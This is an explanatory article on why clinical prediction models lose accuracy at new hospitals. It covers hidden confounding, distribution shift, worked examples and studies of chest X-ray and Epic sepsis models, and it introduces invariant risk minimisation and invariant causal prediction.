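# Clinical prediction models across hospitals: invariant risk minimisation, negative controls and hidden confounding

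## Prediction models, hospitals and hidden confounding

A clinical prediction model is a rule, fitted to past patients' records, that turns one patient's data into a diagnosis or the risk of a future event such as death or relapse. PREDICT, for example, estimates the five-year survival of women with early breast cancer. The inputs can be age, symptoms, blood pressure, laboratory results or the pixels of a scan. Many models are regression equations, and a growing number are neural networks or other machine-learning systems. Researchers produce many such models, but doctors routinely use very few of them. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) cite more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for covid-19 prognosis.

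A prediction model often does worse at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. This is partly because it has learned patterns that reflect how one hospital tests, treats and records its patients rather than how disease works. Much of the problem involves causes that nobody recorded. Invariant risk minimisation is a training method that tries to keep such patterns out of a model. Negative controls, which come from epidemiology, test for associations that should not exist.

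### Sites, validation and two measures of performance

A site is a source of data with its own patients and practices. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, define it as a location in time and space, so the same hospital a few years later counts as a new site. Machine-learning papers call a site an "environment" or a "domain". Models have had trouble moving between sites since the start of computer diagnosis. Lasko et al. report that the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which Homer Warner built in 1961, failed on outside data.

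Developers usually begin with internal validation, evaluating the model on the data source used to develop it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) defines external validation as applying the unchanged model to a different but relevant dataset that played no part in its development. This measures reproducibility if the new patients resemble those in the development data, and transportability if they come from another population or setting. Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary between places and periods, and conclude that nobody can prove that a model is always valid. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found that only 27 of 75 studies of AI models for sepsis in intensive care reported an external validation.

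The most common measure of performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. What counts as good depends on the field. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 might be high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 might be high where prediction is hard. The AUROC also depends on the mix of patients, so a lower value at a new hospital does not by itself prove that anything is wrong with the model.

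Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. *Learning patient-level prediction models across multiple healthcare databases* gives the example that if a well-calibrated model assigns ten patients a 10% risk, one of them should have the event. The AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and halving every predicted risk leaves that ranking unchanged.

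An example from Riley and colleagues shows why validators need both. They took a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, fitted to 2,188 patients from the western United States in a large trial, and applied it to the trial's other 38,642 patients. The AUROC was 0.81, and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted. But the calibration slope, which compares the spread of the predicted risks with what happened and should equal 1, was 0.72, because the model overestimated risk for high-risk patients. Riley and colleagues do not think this makes the model useless, because clinical decisions in that setting depend on risks of perhaps 5% to 10%, where the predictions were accurate.

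### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Lasko and colleagues attribute every failure of transport to a distribution shift: the joint distribution of inputs X and outcome Y in the training data differs from the one the model meets in use. That joint distribution factorises in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

The standard kinds of shift below correspond to different factors. P₁ is the distribution at the training site, and P₂ is the distribution at the new one.

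- **Covariate shift:** P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X), while P(Y | X) stays the same. Developers train a model on younger patients, and doctors then use it on an older population.
- **Label shift:** P₁(Y) ≠ P₂(Y), while P(X | Y) stays the same. A disease is commoner at the second hospital but produces the same symptoms there.
- **Concept shift:** P₁(Y | X) ≠ P₂(Y | X). A revised treatment protocol changes the outcome of patients whose recorded features are identical.

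The clinical cases come from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026), which reserves "concept shift" for cases in which P(X) stays constant. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any difference in P(Y | X), regardless of what else changes. This broader usage is more convenient for hospitals, where several things tend to change together. Some authors add a fourth kind of shift for changes in P(X | Y), as when two scanners produce different images of the same tumour.

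Each type of shift needs a different remedy. Under covariate shift, P(Y | X) stays the same, but the model may predict poorly for types of patient it rarely saw in training. Label shift does change P(Y | X), but in a predictable way. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the outcome for any given X are multiplied by the ratio of the overall odds at the new site to the overall odds at the old one. A hospital that knows its own disease rate can therefore correct the predictions. Concept shift cannot in general be corrected this way, because unlabelled data from the new site do not show how Y now depends on X.

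Investigators can know which distribution shifted without knowing why. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently, so they try importance weighting, a standard correction for covariate shift that gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors that produce different readings for the same patient. The investigators needed to recalibrate the measurements instead.

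*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives two likely origins of concept shift: differences in standards of care, and differences in how common an unobserved prognostic factor is, such as a genomic alteration. Such a factor can raise or lower every patient's risk even if it is unrelated to the model's inputs. The problem is harder when the factor also influences the inputs, because it then confounds their relationship with the outcome.

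### Hidden confounders, and three things that resemble them

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable U that influences both an input X and the outcome Y. A causal diagram shows this as X ← U → Y, where each arrow means that one variable affects another. X and Y become associated even if neither affects the other. In an example from *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, people who carry a cigarette lighter have more strokes because smoking leads to both.

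In *Counterfactual Normalization*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) give the example of a hospital that wants to screen for meningitis. Smoking raises the risk of meningitis and also causes heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers. If the records omit smoking, a beta blocker prescription becomes a sign of meningitis. How well it predicts meningitis depends on how readily local doctors prescribe beta blockers to smokers, which varies between doctors and between hospitals.

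The algebra makes the dependence explicit. Averaging over the values u of the hidden variable gives

P(Y | X) = Σᵤ P(Y | X, U = u) · P(U = u | X)

and Bayes' rule gives the last factor as

P(U = u | X) = P(X | U = u) · P(U = u) / P(X)

Even if the biology, P(Y | X, U), is the same at every hospital, P(Y | X) can differ between hospitals because the prevalence of U varies or because the strength of the link from U to X varies. Subbaswamy and Saria call both cases "domain-dependent confounding".

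Other arrangements, such as mediation, also produce an association between X and Y that varies by hospital, and they are easy to mistake for confounding. A mediator lies on the causal path from X to Y, as when a test result prompts earlier treatment and the treatment prevents a death. The association is then a real effect of X, so a hospital that ordered more tests would save lives. If the association came only from a confounder U (X ← U → Y), ordering more tests would not change any outcomes.

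Selection reverses the causal arrows of confounding, because X and Y (or variables related to them) both affect whether a patient appears in the data. Studying only the patients who appear creates an association between X and Y. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic example, Berkson's bias, in which two risk factors that are unrelated in the general population can become negatively associated among hospital patients. In the meningitis example, a nearby clinic might look after people on beta blockers so well that those without meningitis rarely come to the hospital. The hospital's data would then exaggerate the link between the drug and the disease, even without a common cause. Unlike holding a confounder constant, which removes a spurious association, holding a common effect constant produces one.

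A measurement difference arises when patients in the same true state have different recorded values in different settings. This can happen without a common cause or a filter on who appears in the data. Butler and colleagues mention body mass index, which a clinic may measure but another setting may take from the patient's own report, and the Glasgow coma scale, a rating of consciousness that can vary with the rater.

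All of these can be present at once, and analysts cannot separate them using only a table of X and Y from one hospital. They also need outside knowledge of how the data arose, or another kind of data.

### Two meanings of confounding

Epidemiologists worry about confounding because it biases estimates of a treatment's effect, which is how outcomes would change if patients received it. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, people who take it will die more often than people who do not, and a naive comparison will make the drug look harmful.

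A pure prediction study does not estimate a causal effect, so there is no effect for confounding to bias. In *Prediction or causality?*, Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021) therefore call the concept of confounding "not appropriate" in prediction studies that do not aim at causal effects. They reviewed 180 observational studies from leading medical journals and judged that 46 had confused the aims of prediction and causal research. Of the 47 studies they classed as prediction research, 14 gave the predictors a causal reading and 5 listed residual confounding as a limitation. The causal reading is the dangerous error of the two. For example, taking medication may well predict death, but that does not mean patients would live longer if they stopped taking it. *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* also argues that only research into causes has to consider the causal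 structure behind the data.

If a model stays in the hospital where it was developed, and that hospital's practices don't change, it should use the association that runs through U to predict which patients may die. The association carries real information about U, so removing it would make the predictions worse.

The advice fails when a model moves to another hospital. Butler and colleagues argue that a model needs causal reasoning if it is to hold up under a wide enough range of shifts. The reason is visible in the algebra above, where P(Y | X) contains two terms that differ between hospitals. In work on prediction, "confounding" has therefore acquired a second meaning, which is an association that owes its strength to an unrecorded common cause and so may not hold at another site. A confounded predictor is correct and useful until that association changes, whereas a confounded estimate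 of a treatment effect is wrong from the start.

### An example with three hospitals

Suppose that 30% of patients are frail, that nobody records frailty, and that 40% of frail patients die, compared with 10% of the others. Ordering a certain blood test has no effect on death. Three hospitals treat this same population and differ only in which patients they test, so the death rate at each is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19%.

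Doctors at hospital A order the test when a patient looks unwell, so they order it for 90% of frail patients and 10% of the others. Hospital B orders it for half of all patients, regardless of frailty. Hospital C orders it for 20% of frail patients and 60% of the others, which could happen if the test were routine before planned operations and frail patients seldom had them.

Habits like A's also appear in real records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that the severely ill had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the time of day at which staff order a test also predicts death, in some cases better than the result does.

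Let X be the order (made or not), Y death and U frailty. A model at hospital A sees only X and Y. Bayes' rule gives the share of frail patients among those with an order:

P(frail | order) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 = 0.79

The test itself is harmless, so the risk of death given an order is the average of the two groups' risks:

P(death | order) = 0.79 × 0.40 + 0.21 × 0.10 = 0.34

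Among patients without an order, the frail make up only (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.03 / 0.66 = 4.5%, and the risk is 11%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients at A, 340 get the test. Of these, 270 are frail, of whom 108 die, and 70 are not, of whom 7 die, so 115 of the 340 die. Of the 660 who do not get the test, 12 frail patients and 63 others die, so 75 of the 660 die.

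Repeating these steps for the other hospitals gives the rest of the table. The last row keeps hospital A's ordering rule but doubles the share of frail patients.

| Hospital | Frail patients | Patients with an order | Frail among those with an order | Risk of death with an order | Risk of death without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 34% | 79% | 34% | 11% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 30% | 19% | 19% |
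| C | 30% | 48% | 13% | 14% | 24% |
| A's rule, more frailty | 60% | 58% | 93% | 38% | 14% |

At hospital A, patients with an order have three times the risk of death. At B an order is unrelated to risk, and at C it is associated with lower risk. The patients and the biology are the same at all three hospitals, and each row correctly describes its own hospital. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) call this a clinical presence shift, in which a change in what staff record and when they record it alters the relationship between the recorded data and the outcome, though the population and its outcomes stay the same.

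The best model that can be fitted to A's data predicts a 34% risk of death after an order and 11% otherwise. At A it is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is 0.66, because 61% of the patients who die had an order, against 28% of those who survive. Internal validation would not reveal a problem, even with a million more patients from A. But the AUROC falls to 0.50 at B and 0.42 at C, which is worse than ranking patients at random. The average predicted risk at C is still 22%, not far from the true 19%, so a validator who compared only the averages might accept the model.

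In the last row, the hospital has more frail patients, as it might after a nursing home opened nearby, but its ordering habits are unchanged. The two groups' risks rise to 38% and 14%. A's model still ranks patients nearly as well as before (its AUROC is 0.64), but it underestimates the risk of both groups.

The death rate has risen from 19% to 28%, but this is not label shift, which requires P(X | Y) to stay the same. The share of patients with an order has risen from 61% to 79% among those who die and from 28% to 50% among those who survive. Correcting the odds for label shift would raise the two predictions to 46% and 18%, both further from the truth than the uncorrected figures. One change in a variable that isn't in the data has shifted P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X). Reddy and colleagues make the general point that when U influences both X and Y, a shift in U can produce every kind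 of shift at once.

If the hospitals recorded frailty, a model could predict a 40% risk of death for frail patients and 10% for everyone else. It would be calibrated in every row of the table, and knowing whether the blood test was ordered would not improve its predictions. Without that record, A's developers have data on test orders and deaths, and a test order looks like any other strong predictor.

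How can developers train a model that does not depend on a signal like the order when they cannot observe the variable behind it? And how can they, or a hospital about to adopt their model, detect such dependence?

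## How local practice enters the data, and what it costs at another hospital

The blood test in the three-hospital example predicted death only because of how doctors decided to order it. Much of what a hospital records depends on such decisions. Lasko and colleagues drew a causal diagram of the process and sorted the reasons models fail at new sites into mistakes that developers can avoid and causes that come from the hospitals themselves.

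### From disease to record

The diagram starts with the disease alone. Causes C produce a core problem Z, which produces effects E:

C → Z → E

In a heart attack, Z is the sudden death of heart muscle. Its causes include a clot that blocks an artery, and its effects include chest pain and the release of cardiac enzymes into the blood. Doctors cannot see the muscle dying, but they record laboratory results, images, prescriptions, billing codes and notes. These records are the observed variables O, the only data a prediction model can use.

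The site T influences how staff measure a variable, which variables they measure and when. The "how" depends on instruments, reagents and personnel, and even on financial incentives. Lasko and colleagues represent the decisions about what to measure and when with selection variables S. For an observed variable Oᵢ, Sᵢ = 1 if staff record it and Sᵢ = 0 if they do not. The decision can depend on the site, on the patient's disease and on anything already in the record. Doctors often order a test because they suspect an abnormal result, so

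P(Oᵢ | Sᵢ = 1) ≠ P(Oᵢ | Sᵢ = 0)

The results on file differ systematically from those that untested patients would have had. The existence of a result is then a clue to the patient's condition, just as the test order was in the three-hospital example.

Because the site influences O by all these routes, a model's estimate of P(Y | O) may not hold at another hospital. The diagram implies that the site would stop mattering if a model could use the causes and effects themselves:

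Y ⊥ T | C, E

This means that among patients with the same causes and effects, knowing the hospital does not improve the prediction. In the three-hospital example, recording frailty would achieve this. The independence holds only if C includes patients' treatment, since treatment also varies by hospital and affects who dies. C and E are largely unobserved, so the remedy that Lasko and colleagues propose starts by estimating them from O.

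### Failures that developers can prevent

An overfitted model has learned coincidences in its training sample. It does worse on any new patients, including those at the same hospital, so a sound internal test detects the overfitting. Lasko and colleagues think a noticeable share of reported transport failures are due to unrecognised overfitting.

A leak puts information into the training data that doctors will not have when they use the model. Suppose developers of a sepsis model take the records of sepsis patients from admission to the onset of sepsis, and the records of everyone else from admission to discharge. Staff usually take patients off a ventilator shortly before discharge, so the model learns to treat this event as a sign that a patient will not develop sepsis. Information can also leak from the training set into the test set. CheXNet is a 2017 network that detects pneumonia on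 chest X-rays. Its developers at first split their data by image rather than by patient, so images of one person could appear in both sets. After they corrected the error, the network still failed to transport to other sites.

Mismatched definitions are easy to overlook because the variables have the same names. Two hospitals may both use LOINC, a standard set of codes for laboratory tests, and still give equivalent tests different codes or report the same test in different units. A model that relies on one hospital's codes or units will do worse at the other, even if the patients are similar.

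The remaining mistake is using a model for a purpose it was not trained for. The standard example is a pneumonia model, though researchers disagree about what went wrong with it.

### The asthma case

In 1997 researchers trained a model to predict which hospital patients with pneumonia would die, because they wanted to know which patients could safely go home. They had no data on that, so they explicitly assumed that patients with a low risk of dying in hospital would also have a low risk at home. A 2015 evaluation of an interpretable method, whose individual terms a reader can inspect, found that the assumption failed for patients with asthma. These patients survived more often than others with pneumonia because they were more likely to go straight to intensive care.

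Suppose, using invented numbers, that on an ordinary ward 16% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die, compared with 10% of those without. Intensive care cuts the risk for patients with asthma to 4%, so the hospital sends all of them there and treats the others on the ward. Its records will show 4% mortality with asthma and 10% without. A model fitted to these records gives correct risks for patients who will receive the hospital's usual care. But if doctors used it to decide whom to send home, they would start with the patients with asthma, who most need intensive care.

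Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, call the treatment policy "a confounding factor" and say that models erroneously predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Lasko and colleagues, replying to earlier versions of this reading, argue that the model correctly predicted how likely a patient was to survive with inpatient care, but that its users were asking a causal question about what would happen if they sent the patient home.

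Lasko and colleagues have the stronger argument about the original data. Intensive care lies on the causal path from asthma to survival, so it is a mediator and not a confounder. But the model can fail even when users ask it the right question. If it is used at a hospital that treats asthma patients on the ward, it will predict a 4% risk of death where the true risk is 16%. Users there still want to know who dies under usual care, which is what the model was trained to predict, but usual care is different. Chen and colleagues are right that the treatment policy matters even for pure prediction.

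The right remedy depends on what is wrong with the model. The 2015 researchers proposed changing the weight of asthma, and any other weights that seemed counterintuitive, by hand. Lasko and colleagues object that this changes the model without acknowledging that it was built to answer a different question. An edited weight no longer matches survival under inpatient care, and data on inpatients cannot supply the right weight for patients at home. Testing at more hospitals might not help either. If they all sent patients with asthma to intensive care, the model would pass every test and still be unsafe for deciding who goes home.

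### Differences that come with the hospital

Even a developer who avoids all these mistakes will meet hospitals whose data differ. One reason is that the causes of disease vary from place to place. Heart attacks and their effects, for example, vary with the local population's genetics, diet, exercise and medication. A simple difference in prevalence is fairly easy to correct. But a different mix of causes can also change the mix of subtypes within one diagnosis, and some subtypes are easier to predict than others. Lasko and colleagues point out that performance can even improve at a new site with more of an easy subtype, and that someone could exploit this to build a test set that overstates a model's performance.

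The other reason is the way each hospital provides and records care. A powerful model can learn to predict from which machine took an X-ray, whether a laboratory ran a test at the weekend, or which physician ordered it. Machine-learning researchers call a pattern a shortcut when it predicts the outcome in the training data but reflects how the data arose rather than the disease. Lasko and colleagues dislike the term's suggestion that the model is cheating. Ordinary training does not distinguish shortcuts from patterns that reflect the disease, and radiologists also want to know who ordered an X-ray and why.

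They argue that these inherent differences probably cause many transport failures, but they knew of no experiment that had measured how much of the failure is inherent rather than preventable. Most studies of real hospitals mix the two kinds of failure.

### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

In an influential early study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same type of neural network on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept each patient's images together when they divided the data. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia on images not used in training.

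| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 when Zech and colleagues tested it on the two hospitals' images together, far above its score at either one separately. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. If one patient with pneumonia and one without are drawn at random from the combined test set, there is about a 73% chance that the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, and a 25% chance that both come from the same hospital. A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gets the 73% right and ties on the 25%, for an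 AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule and measured 0.861.

A network can use the rule only if it can recognise the hospital from the image. One trained to do this was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. Metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture helped, but cropping them out would not have been enough to hide the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average.

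They then tested directly whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals together | AUROC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
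| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital was associated with pneumonia, the better the network did on the combined test. This advantage disappeared at Indiana. The experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of natural datasets because the researchers controlled the strength of the association. But the Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, and the confidence intervals are nearly 0.2 wide.

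The 34.2% pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai is partly a product of local practice. Most of its images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. The researchers also used a looser standard for labelling Mount Sinai's images than at the other two sites, counting an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Part of the apparent difference between populations is therefore a preventable mismatch of definitions.

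### Harder patients or a worse model

External validations usually compare a model's score at home with its score elsewhere. This mixes up two things, because the patients elsewhere may be harder or easier to rank for any model. Write AUC(s, t) for the AUROC at hospital t of a model trained at hospital s. Then

AUC(s, s) − AUC(s, t) = [AUC(s, s) − AUC(t, t)] + [AUC(t, t) − AUC(s, t)]

The left side is the drop that a validator reports. The bracket containing AUC(s, s) compares two models, each at its own hospital, and measures roughly how much harder it is to predict outcomes for the new patients. The bracket containing AUC(s, t) is the AUC the new hospital loses by importing a model instead of training its own.

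The X-ray results show how much this matters. The NIH network dropped by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network dropped by 0.085 at NIH, which makes the Mount Sinai network look like the worse traveller. The split gives

- NIH to Mount Sinai: 0.055 = −0.052 + 0.107
- Mount Sinai to NIH: 0.085 = 0.052 + 0.033

Mount Sinai's patients were easier to rank, which hid about half of the performance the NIH network lost there. When the Mount Sinai network was tested at NIH, most of its drop came from patients who were harder to rank. If Mount Sinai's patients had been a little easier still, the NIH network's AUROC would not have fallen, and a validator might have concluded that it transferred perfectly. For the same reason, the nearly stable results at Indiana do not prove that nothing was lost there. Indiana had too few cases to train a local network for comparison.

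In the three-hospital example, A's model ranks patients at B at least as well as a model trained at B would. At C, a locally trained model would score 0.58, compared with 0.42 for A's model.

A local model is a fair benchmark only if the hospital has enough data to train a good one. NIH had about a tenth as many pneumonia images as Mount Sinai, so its local network was probably weaker than it could have been, which would understate the loss. A local model can also rely on shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

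The idea of a local benchmark is old. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1981 study by Tim de Dombal in which a hospital's own probabilities did slightly better than pooled ones, and those from another site did much worse than both.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies electronic record software to many US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

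In 2021 a team at Michigan Medicine published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63, against Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis. But much of the gap in AUROC came from definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal agencies and excluded scores from after the intervention. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. The difference between Epic's figures and 0.63 is therefore a poor estimate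 of how much performance the model lost by moving to Michigan.

The timing of predictions matters because the original model used antibiotics as an input. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes them, the model's prediction can reflect that suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the disease, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

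The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine networked hospitals. In the study, the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness in very sick patients.

All this concerns version 1. Epic released version 2 in 2022, but in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reported these figures and evaluated version 2 prospectively on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Each system had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients.

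| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients above that score who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

On the same patients, version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

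Because all four systems had tuned the model locally, the spread in AUROC from 0.82 to 0.92 reflects differences between their patients more than how well the model transfers. Sepsis that begins outside the hospital is probably easier to predict, and Emory and MetroHealth had more of it. A model moved from Michigan to MetroHealth could therefore perform much worse than a local model and still have a higher AUROC than it had in Michigan. Wong and colleagues could not measure how the model performs without tuning.

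Local practice also affected the evaluation. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available. Following this advice removed 30% of sepsis cases from the analysis at Michigan and 10% at Emory, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw blood and process the test. The outcome also depends on what doctors do. The study's definition of sepsis requires a culture order and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody suspected or treated does not count as a case. Alerts may also prompt the orders that make a patient count as a case, although sepsis rates did not change after the model went live.

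In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that feedback by running version 2 without showing clinicians its scores. They trained it locally at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, and tested it on 198,494 later encounters. For the same model and patients, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis they used. Changing the definition alone can therefore change the AUROC as much as changing hospitals did in the study by Wong and colleagues.

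In the same study, under the definition used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and sepsis occurred in only 0.3% of them. These patients are easy to rank below sicker ones, so including them raises the overall AUROC. A validator who includes them at one hospital and leaves them out at another could find a difference of 0.14 without any change in the model. The choice of cut-off for predictions also matters. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC dropped to 0.75 when they kept only predictions from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Cutting off at blood cultures or antibiotics did not cause a similar drop.

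### Deaths in intensive care across the United States

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, examined transport more systematically than the sepsis studies, which follow one product. They used records of 70,126 intensive care stays at 179 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. At each of the ten hospitals with the most stays, they trained a logistic regression to predict death in hospital, then tested it at the others. The inputs were age, whether the patient had come for elective surgery, and 12 measurements from the first day. They used 1,631 stays from each hospital so that differences in sample size would not distort the comparison, and repeated the procedure on 100 random samples.

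Models typically ranked patients only slightly worse at the test hospital than at the training hospital. The median change in AUROC was −0.018, and the middle half of the changes ran from −0.065 to +0.032, so many models did better at the test hospital. But models from the hospital with the most patients, which also had an unusually low death rate, had a median loss of 0.087. All these figures compare a model's scores at two hospitals, so they include differences in how easy each hospital's patients were to rank. They don't measure how much better a model trained at the test hospital would have done.

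Calibration was weaker, with a median slope of 0.85 instead of the ideal 1. Local practice is only part of the reason, because the slope fell by a median of 0.07 on transfer, about half the shortfall. The rest was probably already present at the training hospital, as one would expect from overfitting on small samples. When Singh and colleagues pooled hospitals into four regions and used 5,000 stays from each, the median slope rose to 0.97 and the median loss of AUROC almost disappeared. The regional models had both more patients and more varied hospitals, and the study does not separate the two benefits.

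Singh and colleagues also compared African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with all other patients. They measured how often a model failed to flag patients who later died. When models were moved between hospitals, this rate differed between the two groups by a median of about 9 percentage points, and the higher rate was sometimes in one group and sometimes in the other. AUROC and calibration did not predict where these gaps would appear. Some of the gap must be noise, since 1,631 stays at typical death rates include perhaps 60 to 150 deaths, and one hospital had only 74 minority patients. In the larger regional samples, the median gap was 4 points. The 2026 study of Epic's version 2 found no major differences by race beyond those that followed from how common sepsis was in each group, but its models had been tuned locally.

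The inputs differed significantly between every pair of the ten hospitals, though the size of the difference correlated only weakly with the loss in performance. A hospital considering another's model can compare the two sets of patient records before seeing any outcomes, but this evidence suggests that the comparison would do little to predict how well the model will work there.

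## Invariant risk minimisation: definition and algorithm

Pooled training ignores which hospital each record came from, although hospitals always know this. In the three-hospital example, a model trained on the pooled records of A and B learns only that patients with a test order die more often on average. Analysing the two hospitals separately shows that the association is strong at A and absent at B. Invariance methods use such differences to search for relationships between inputs and outcome that are the same at every training site, in the hope that these will also hold at a hospital that supplied no data. Machine-learning researchers call this goal domain generalisation.

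### Invariant causal prediction

The idea came from research on causes. Suppose a set of inputs contains all the direct causes of an outcome. If something changes the inputs but not the way they produce the outcome, the outcome's distribution given those inputs stays the same. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) presents a method, invariant causal prediction, that searches for sets of inputs for which this distribution stays the same and uses them to infer which inputs are causes.

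Write S for a set of inputs and X_S for their values. The set is invariant if, for every pair of sites e and f,

Pₑ(Y | X_S) = P_f(Y | X_S)

In the linear version, one regression equation holds everywhere, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors. The procedure has two steps:

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test whether it is invariant, at a significance level α such as 5%. One such test fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance at each site.
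2. Return only the inputs that appear in every subset the test did not reject.

If S* is the true set of direct causes, the returned set lies inside S* with probability at least 1 − α, because the test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α. When the test does not reject S*, S* is one of the sets that the procedure intersects, so the intersection cannot contain any variable outside S*.

To keep this guarantee, the method often has to return few variables or none. Suppose the hospitals in the example did record frailty, and an analyst compared A with the hospital that has A's ordering rule but twice as many frail patients. The death rates differ (19% and 28%), so the test rejects the empty set. It also rejects the test order alone, because the risk given an order differs between the two hospitals. It accepts frailty alone and frailty together with the order, so the method correctly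 returns frailty. If the analyst instead compared A with B, where 19% of patients also die, the test would accept the empty set and the method would return nothing.

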